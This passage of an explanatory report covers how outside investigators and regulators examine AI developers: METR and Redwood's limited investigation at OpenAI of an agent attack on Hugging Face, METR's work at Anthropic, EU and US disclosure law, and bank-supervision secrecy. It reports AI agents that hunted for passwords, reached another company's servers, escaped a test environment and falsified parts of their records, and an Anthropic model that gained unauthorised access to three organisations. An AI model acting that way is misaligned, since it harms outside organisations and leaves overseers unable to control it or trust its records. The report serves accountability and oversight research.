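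Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without a public announcement from METR. This made it safer to join an untried process, because a company that left for a harmless reason would not have to explain itself to the press. But readers can't know whether any company left. If six had joined and the two with the worst results had withdrawn, the public would have seen the same list of four names. The option also gave companies leverage in disputes with METR, since a company that disliked its private report could threaten to withdraw.

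**Companies could not veto the public report.** Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit its reports for approval. Under the new terms, a company could withhold facts but could not forbid a conclusion. METR calls this a meaningful improvement but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI kept more control over the investigation of the Hugging Face attack that summer. On 29 July it agreed on seven questions with the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research. They could ask:

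- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had received;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they concealed their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour, a question that OpenAI asked for.

The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, own inquiry or planned fixes. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded related activity before and after.

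The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and they spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. The plan was for a single two-day visit, but Wijk and colleagues report that doubts about the data led OpenAI to invite the investigators back twice.

| Visit | What OpenAI provided | What the investigators made of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; late on the last day, a full copy of the agents' message board | Too many doubts and too little time for confident conclusions |
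| 5–6 August | More time with the same material, and explanations of how OpenAI had selected it | The transcripts covered a minority of the relevant activity, about 30% by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts found by a simple search, some of them already in the first set | The combined set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |

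The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of some records. Their report would have missed this if they had stopped after the two planned days.

The investigators could measure how much was missing from the transcripts because the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, was a second record of the same events. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. In the final set of transcripts, they traced 93 messages to the exact action and believed they had found the agent behind another six. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages from missing agents could still be about 5%. The method is useful for any audit in which a company selects the evidence. But OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board, so the check couldn't have exposed events deleted from both records.

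The three investigators could not read all the material in six days because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in credits at OpenAI's expense. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators found no case of the model lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which let them cover more material but did not make the reading more reliable.

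Both sides agreed at the start that OpenAI's right to redact would not cover the general scope and terms of the work. The private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. OpenAI also removed part of the name that one agent had chosen for itself. The investigators paraphrased some of the other excerpts and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Sceptical readers can't check these against the original wording, and the investigators themselves were sometimes unsure what an agent had meant.

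OpenAI sent back comments or redactions four times between the first draft on 1 August and publication on 26 August. Some of its comments went beyond confidentiality, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Readers can see where the investigators paraphrased an excerpt, but not where they softened or strengthened a sentence. OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its own report, but they did not see that report before it was published.

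### The dispute over independence

Several members of Congress thought the terms were too restrictive. Citing the New York Times, a letter to OpenAI published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused the company of having "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only one week. CyberScoop quotes Senator Hawley's complaint that the investigators "had limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. A letter from Representative Casar's office argued that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing information to the public.

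Blumenthal's complaint about the data is nearly right. The agreed period was 18 days, and OpenAI supplied one earlier transcript on request, but almost all the other data came from one week. The limits on the questions matter more because they excluded OpenAI's training methods, safeguards and response, where an independent finding could have embarrassed the company most.

The investigators defend the arrangement by pointing to how much access they received. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, brought them in while its own inquiry was still running, and broadened the data when they questioned it. In Redwood's summary of the work, they call the sharing of data and access to staff an excellent precedent. They also knew that a painful experience could lead developers to keep outsiders away after the next serious incident. They concede that this concern affected their judgement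 while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but stand by their conclusions.

Their answer supports the findings about what the agents did, which rest on a large body of evidence and a published check for gaps, but it can't make up for the questions they agreed not to ask. The worry about deterring cooperation applies to every visit by invitation, but not to a body that can legally demand records. Congress has some power to do this, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Hawley opened a Senate probe in September and sent OpenAI 16 questions.

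### What METR wants investigators to have

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a thorough investigation would need. The table compares METR's proposals, as The Decoder summarises them, with what the investigators got.

| METR's proposal | What the OpenAI investigation allowed |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the unreleased model behind most of the agents |
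| Read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments | Most of the relevant transcripts from one week |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since causes in training were out of scope |
| Remove parts of the training data and see how behaviour changes | Nothing, for the same reason |

METR acknowledged that an investigation on this scale could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind, but no outside group has published the longer investigation that would follow. METR also wants developers to log such incidents systematically so that investigators can compare them, and wants independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, the inquiries into the worst ones.

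### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A longer visit to Anthropic showed that deeper access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic was letting METR researchers use its internal systems much as employees do.

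In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR warns at the start of the report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

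This redaction statement is more useful to readers than the one in the Frontier Risk Report. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see that the estimate rests largely on hidden material and give it less weight than a result with published data.

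Readers can't tell from the table whether METR interpreted the hidden material correctly. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have reached a different figure from the same documents. A second group of investigators, also bound to secrecy, could read the evidence separately and publish its own estimate. Anthropic would not have to publish anything more, but more people would know its secrets.

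Anthropic removed so much partly because the visit concerned how fast its research was progressing and why, which is among the most useful things a competitor could learn. The OpenAI investigators mostly studied what agents had done during a failed test, and they could report most of that without revealing how to build the model.

### How METR protects what it sees

METR can do this work only if companies trust it with their secrets. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and labels its documents and chat channels accordingly. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know what it can do, when its evaluation takes place or even which company made it. They call the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and its developer "the playful-panda lab". Only they can send the model questions or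 read its answers. They keep the code for each evaluation in a separate copy that colleagues can't open.

New employees practise handling awkward questions in mock conversations. The policy also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on the screen outside a room, or a forecast on a public prediction market about something they know from work. Even a truthful denial can reveal information. If an employee says that METR doesn't have one company's new model but refuses to answer about another's, the listener can guess that METR has the second model.

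These rules also limit what METR's staff can contribute to public debate. They may cite specific results that are already public, but they should not make sweeping statements in conversation, such as that no company is close to a certain ability, because listeners could take this as inside knowledge. As a result, the people who know most about unreleased models have little freedom to correct mistaken claims about them.

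In a security update that August, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running agents on a personal rented server. A flaw in the server's AI-written software disabled the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the digital key it used to reach a developer's public models, and used the key for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000.

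The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR had no bill to check, which partly explains why nobody noticed. METR also could not set a spending limit on the key, and its normal tests use a lot of computing anyway. The key worked only for models already public, so no company lost a secret. A key for unreleased models would have been far more serious, because the attacker could have collected those models' answers for three weeks.

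The second incident came closer to exposing confidential material. In early May, hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally put a database query tool online through its public transcript viewer, and a bug in the tool could have let people read unpublished test results. The database was supposed to hold results only from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive outputs, a category that covers outputs from private models and hidden reasoning.

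An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had interacted briefly with the tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything non-public. METR had taken the tool offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. After an investigation with its security consultants, METR believes that nobody took sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending.

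METR's silos helped in March, because the researcher whose server was attacked had no sensitive access, but helped less in May, when sensitive data had ended up in the wrong database. METR's account of that mistake will strengthen the case of developers who want outsiders to hold as little sensitive data as possible, though government bodies, including bank regulators, have had breaches too.

Investigators can leave the records at the company, as the Hugging Face investigators did when they analysed the transcripts on OpenAI's premises. This avoids creating a second copy that hackers could steal, but it makes later checking harder. While writing up their findings elsewhere, the investigators wanted to know which agent had ordered the search for Hugging Face passwords. They had a likely name from one line of reasoning, but couldn't go back to the transcripts to confirm it.

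## What can AI regulators demand, and what secrecy do they owe?

METR could read records at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies allowed it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to demand documents from AI developers, test their models and fine those that refuse. These powers come from the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026. In the United States, state laws rely mainly on what developers publish and report about themselves.

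### What developers must document in the EU

The AI Act has detailed documentation rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which normally means those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Article 53* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act requires developers to prepare different documents for different readers.

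| Document | Who gets it | What protects the developer's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training, testing and test results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | The authorities' duty of confidentiality |
| Information on what the model can and can't do | Companies that build the model into their own products | The developer may protect trade secrets |
| Summary of the training content | Everyone | The Commission's template, which asks for less detail about private data |

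The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Even the document for business customers covers things that developers often keep secret. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on data protection law, lists the model's architecture, number of parameters and training data provenance among the document's minimum contents. Developers that openly release a model's weights and architecture under a free licence don't have to prepare the first two documents, unless the model has systemic risk.

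The Act requires only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to log events automatically. Developers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and developers must give authorities access on a reasoned request. The July amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that books travel or writes software usually wouldn't count as high-risk, so the Act won't guarantee a log of what most agents do.

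### How far the Commission can look

*Article 91* in the European Commission's edition lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose, the legal basis, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. *Article 92* in the same edition lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

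*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the access the European Commission can demand, including source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can use. As written, this is deeper than the highest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

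The Commission can also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Like the double-blind evaluation of Gemini, this keeps test questions out of the developer's files. But the order alone doesn't show that the developer complied. An enclave could provide evidence of compliance, and the regulation doesn't prevent the Commission from asking for one.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's ties to AI developers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and check the expert's security arrangements. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence or skill, but the Commission decides. The rule on contracts could be awkward, because the people with the most experience of testing unreleased models gained it through agreements with developers. Such an agreement counts against an expert's independence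 but doesn't automatically exclude them.

Developers that refuse access or give misleading answers risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover under *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. In its guidance on these new powers, the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if those are not sufficient.

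### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mills (2026) reports more than 30 recipients in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

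The Commission took a harsher tone in September, when a spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that it could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office acted because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

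These are all demands for information. The Commission has not announced using its power to examine a model's internals, so nobody knows how a developer would respond to a demand for employee-level access.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the question as whether the Act applies to models that escape a testing environment. The Act mostly regulates models that a developer has put on the market and exempts earlier research and testing. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model. But the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents reached another company's servers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this attack, but that developers may not have to report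 future ones.

### What the Commission must keep secret

*Article 78*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may request only data that is strictly necessary. They must also secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a hacker could steal, but it could leave a later investigator unable to check the original evidence.

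The duty of confidentiality does not stop authorities from issuing warnings or exchanging information with one another. The Commission and national governments may also share secrets with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements. The article exempts cases covered by the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, which protect, for example, people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

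Secrecy is harder to maintain when the Commission wants to fine a developer, because the developer has a right to see the evidence against it. Suppose the file on OpenAI contained security records from Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff would see only redacted copies of the documents the Commission cites. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the whole file unredacted, but they couldn't tell OpenAI what the hidden parts contained. If one of them took a job with OpenAI or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, that person and OpenAI would each have to tell the Commission.

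A company that wants part of a document kept secret may have to justify the claim, supply a redacted version and describe each deletion without giving the secret away. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, the company has a week to object. If the Commission still wants to disclose the information, it must give its reasons and wait at least another week, which gives the company time to ask a court to intervene. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI could remove almost any non-public fact and nobody could overrule it.

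### How much should the public learn about training data?

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, with no option to submit parts of it confidentially. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights while taking account of trade secrets. The Commission's July 2025 template requires developers to name the main public and licensed datasets but lets them describe private ones in more general terms.

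Developers have a reason to prefer vague descriptions. Maienza, in *Trade Secrets in the AI Era*, a law firm's article, explains that an AI system's competitive advantage often comes from how its developer trained it rather than from its source code. But Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that most of what the summary must include is not a trade secret. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, so its name is hardly valuable know-how. A developer's rules for picking the best pages might be a trade secret, but the template doesn't require them. A rival also couldn't reliably work them out from the list, since many different rules could produce a similar collection.

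This argument is convincing for the names of public datasets but weaker for the exact proportions in which a developer mixes them, because a rival who learned the proportions could skip many expensive experiments. Margoni and King accept that some specialised collections, such as annotated medical images, can be trade secrets.

In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring company cited trade secrecy when someone asked how it had processed their data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company had to give the disputed information to an authority or a court, rather than decide for itself what to withhold. The authority or court would then weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. Margoni and King want the same procedure for training data. Developers would publish the names of their datasets and send the AI Office the parts they consider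 secret, with reasons. The Office would decide what to release.

The ruling doesn't require this. It concerns a person's right to information about their own data, and the AI Act gives no identical right to a novelist who suspects that a developer trained on her books. The procedure would also create a lot of work, and Margoni and King warn that authorities' limited capacity could itself become the obstacle to transparency.

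### The route for researchers

The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to a developer's data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives them a right to data, but only from platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had 41.3 million monthly users there in the six months to March 2025.

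Under Article 40 of that act, researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must examine a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or children, and they must publish the results free of charge. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based makes the final decision and sends the platform a request that gives reasons. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.

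The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative, such as different data. The coordinator has 15 days to decide. A platform therefore can't refuse a request just by saying the data is secret, as it could in the Christchurch Call pilot.

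Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data only since 29 October 2025. The first enforcement concerned a simpler right, access to data that is already public on a platform. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Coordinators can expect harder disputes over internal data if platforms resist sharing even public posts.

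### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new model that summarizes their risk assessments and describes the role of any outside evaluators, though the law does not require an audit.

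Developers may redact these publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can therefore recover the missing text, but until then readers depend on the developer's account of what it removed.

Other information goes to the state in confidence. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Every developer the law covers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days. This law, the main American one on the subject, did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, the most closely studied AI incident of the year. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack did not count as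 a critical safety incident because the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and on model behaviour outside an evaluation.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already handles companies' secrets because it supervises banks and insurers.

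Anything a developer sends to a government might later become public through a records request. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, and has a separate exemption for bank examination reports. In *Food Marketing Institute v Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. The agency must still release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt information.

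SB 53 instead exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries entirely from California's public-records law. Developers can write more frankly because journalists and competitors can't get these documents through records requests. But the public also can't see the harmless parts, or use the documents to check whether officials ignored a warning.

### Federal demands and bills

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can investigate AI companies without a special AI law. It can demand documents and testimony when investigating unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, it could ask a developer for records of safety incidents or evidence that the developer keeps its privacy promises. These demands can cover more than SB 53's reporting duty because the FTC chooses what to ask.

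Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC can't release the answers in response to a public-records request, and an employee who discloses them without authority commits a crime. The agency can share them with other law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality. It can't withhold them from congressional committees, although it has to notify the company. The FTC can also use the answers in court, but the company may ask the judge to seal the sensitive parts. The public may therefore learn a lot if the FTC brings a case, but almost nothing if it closes the investigation quietly.

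No federal law requires independent audits of frontier developers, but several proposals in Congress would tighten oversight. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models and let it demand code, training data and weights. Mills reports that Senators Schatz and Warner introduced another bill in September 2026. It would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

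Any audit law would have to specify who may read the auditor's report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a summary or redacted version for the public, and the full report for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. It also recommends a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could check whether an auditor had agreed to redactions too readily.

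### One incident report in two places

Suppose an agent running on a widely sold model escapes its developer's control and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The death makes this a serious incident under the EU's rules for models with systemic risk and a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. If the hospital is in Europe and the developer is in California, the developer may have to report the incident to authorities in both places.

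| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services |
| How soon? | Without undue delay | Within 15 days; a separate warning within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| May the developer redact it first? | The Act gives no such right | The right to redact covers only published documents |
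| Who else may see it? | Other EU authorities, and foreign regulators with confidentiality agreements | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies |
| Can the public request it? | Yes, but the Commission may refuse all or part | No |
| What must officials publish? | Nothing about a single report | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |

California officials can pass the report on more freely than the table suggests. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing it, but the law doesn't require recipients to sign a confidentiality agreement. The yearly summary may also fail to hide the developer's identity. The law applies to very few companies, so if the news has covered a death at a hospital, readers will easily guess which company reported it.

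In the EU, someone who requests the report can argue that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the developer's commercial interests. The Commission decides, and its decision can be challenged in court. The Commission can also refuse if publication would undermine an investigation, so the report may stay secret until the case closes.

These rules don't help if the developer doesn't file a report. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack, but a Commission spokesman confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, and that the Act doesn't make it entirely clear how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. A developer that is unsure whether to report can therefore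 wait for the Office to ask.

Changing a system can also erase evidence before officials examine it. Under the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, the developer of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes of an incident. A general-purpose model isn't automatically a high-risk system, so the developer in the hospital case might be free to retrain or replace the model before informing the authorities.

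The hospital and the patient's family have no right under either law to read the developer's report. They could sue the developer and ask the court to order disclosure, as the newspapers did with ChatGPT's logs, but a protective order might stop them from sharing the report's contents with anyone else.

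## How do bank supervisors obtain secrets and keep them?

The European Commission has had its powers over AI developers for only a few months. US bank examiners have inspected private companies' books since the 1860s, so legislators and courts have had time to decide who may read a supervisor's files and what a company gives up by handing over its papers.

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the state-chartered banks that have joined it and the companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the remaining state-chartered banks. State agencies also supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

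### From notice to rating

Federal law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can't withhold a document on the grounds that it contains a trade secret or describes a customer's debts. Customers can't object either, because the law that restricts federal agencies' access to people's bank records exempts supervisors. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years.

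Examiners must normally conduct a full on-site examination of each bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) announced a rule in September that makes more banks eligible for the longer cycle. Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* puts the number of additional eligible banks at nearly 200.

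1. Some weeks beforehand, the agency tells the bank when the examination will start and sends a list of documents it wants, such as board minutes, loan data and internal audit reports.
2. Examiners read these and decide where to look more closely. They may pick a sample of loans, for example, and check whether each borrower's file supports the value the bank puts on the loan.
3. They interview staff and test the bank's controls.
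4. They discuss their draft findings with the managers, who can correct mistakes or argue.
5. The agency sends the board of directors a written report with a rating.
6. The bank replies with a plan for fixing the problems, and examiners later check whether it has done so.

The rating system is called CAMELS, after capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and give the bank an overall score on the same scale. A bad score can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and stop it from buying another bank. A bank that disagrees can appeal within the agency that rated it.

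Teams of examiners monitor the largest banks all year, because one visit a year is not enough. They often work from desks inside the bank, and they examine one line of business after another.

If a bank ignores a warning in its report, the agency can issue a formal order and then impose fines. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the two agencies told examiners to focus on material financial risks. The new standards also give less weight to faults in process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. This may make it harder for an examiner to issue a warning solely because a bank keeps poor records of how it uses AI.

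### Reading files without taking copies

Bank examiners, too, can avoid making extra copies that hackers could steal. The *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (July 2026), from the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, set out a common procedure for the most sensitive material, such as network diagrams, succession plans and detailed results of penetration tests, in which a bank hires people to attack its own systems.

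The bank first tells examiners which documents it considers highly sensitive. If the examiners agree, they can read the documents at the bank or directly on its systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary. *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*, a guide from the securities industry's trade group, SIFMA, also suggests screen-sharing and applications that the bank hosts.

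The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked in a similar way when they read transcripts at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI could decide what they saw. A bank can complain to its regulator about how examiners handle a document, but the examiners can still take a copy if they decide the official record needs one. When it announced the statement, the FDIC (2026) said the agencies would have access to sensitive information "at all times during an examination".

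The agencies also promised to tell banks about a serious breach of confidential information within 72 hours, though nobody can enforce this promise. The 72 hours start only once the agency has reason to believe a breach occurred and has worked out which banks it affects. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that banks have just 36 hours to report their own serious breaches. That deadline is a binding rule.

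### The rules that keep the file secret

In return for giving supervisors access to its records, a bank gets strong protection for what it hands over. The examination report, the rating, the letters between the bank and its supervisor, and the documents in the agency's file become confidential supervisory information. Different laws prohibit different people from disclosing it.

Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act allows federal agencies to withhold anything "contained in or related to" reports on the examination, operation or condition of a financial institution. Courts have read these words broadly, and in 1980 a federal appeals court applied them to banks that had already closed. The exemption covers far more than trade secrets; for example, it protects an examiner's opinion that a bank's managers are incompetent.

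Exemption 8 lets an agency refuse a request for information, but it doesn't prohibit anyone from disclosing that information. Congress has separately made it a crime for examiners to disclose confidential supervisory information, as Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information* explains. The agencies' own regulations limit what banks can disclose.

The regulations for national banks are in Part 4 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), a bank currently needs the agency's approval before it discloses confidential supervisory information, with some exceptions. A bank can show its examination report to its own directors, staff, lawyers and auditors when its business requires it. Someone suing the bank normally has to ask the OCC for the report. Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Confidential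 Supervisory Information and FOIA Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes the rules of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve as broadly similar.

The agencies treat examination reports, including the copies they give banks, as their own property. Banks didn't receive the reports until 1916. Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*, trace the ownership claim back to at least 1943. In 1974 the OCC first warned that unauthorised disclosure could be a crime under a law against stealing government property, but the three lawyers reject that reading of the law.

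A supervisor's file is secret, but a bank can still disclose some of the facts in it. If a bank discovers that its fraud-detection software misses a common kind of theft, it can tell investors about the fault and the losses, but not that examiners criticised its managers for the fault. An OCC proposal of August 2026 would make this distinction explicit. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that the OCC's copy of a business plan could be confidential while the bank's copy is not. The law firm doubts that the proposal would settle harder cases, such as an internal memo that discusses a regulatory problem.

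The rules can also stop a bank from explaining a problem to the company best placed to fix it. In *Modernizing Supervisory Information Sharing*, Seifert compares this to charades, in which the bank has to hint at what examiners found while its technology supplier guesses. She works for a financial technology company that would benefit from looser rules, but her complaint would also apply to a bank whose chatbot runs on another company's model.

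### Papers that a court would not see

A bank's lawyers may have written candidly about a product's weaknesses. In a lawsuit, attorney-client privilege normally protects that advice from the other side. But a client who shows the advice to an outsider, even a government agency, usually loses the privilege. A customer suing a bank that had shown such advice to examiners could therefore have quoted it in court.

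Congress changed the law in 2006 so that anyone who gives privileged papers to a bank supervisor in the course of supervision keeps the privilege against everybody else (12 U.S.C. § 1828(x)). The supervisor can use a privileged letter to correct the bank, but a customer still can't demand to see it.

The statute doesn't settle whether examiners can require banks to show them privileged papers. The agencies maintain that they can, and many banks' lawyers disagree. The dispute matters less in practice because sharing the papers with examiners doesn't waive the bank's privilege against others, so a bank has less to lose by cooperating.

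### Why the law protects so much

The OCC's main argument is that secrecy makes bankers more candid. Examiners can demand documents, but they also depend on what bankers say and don't write down, such as a risk manager's doubts about a new kind of loan. She would have good reason to keep those doubts to herself if a journalist could later read them. A court quoted by Brookings reasoned that supervision depends on extensive and informal communication between banks and their supervisors. The OCC's argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the warnings that bankers would have withheld without secrecy. It is also a better reason to protect conversations than to protect a rating or a decades-old report.

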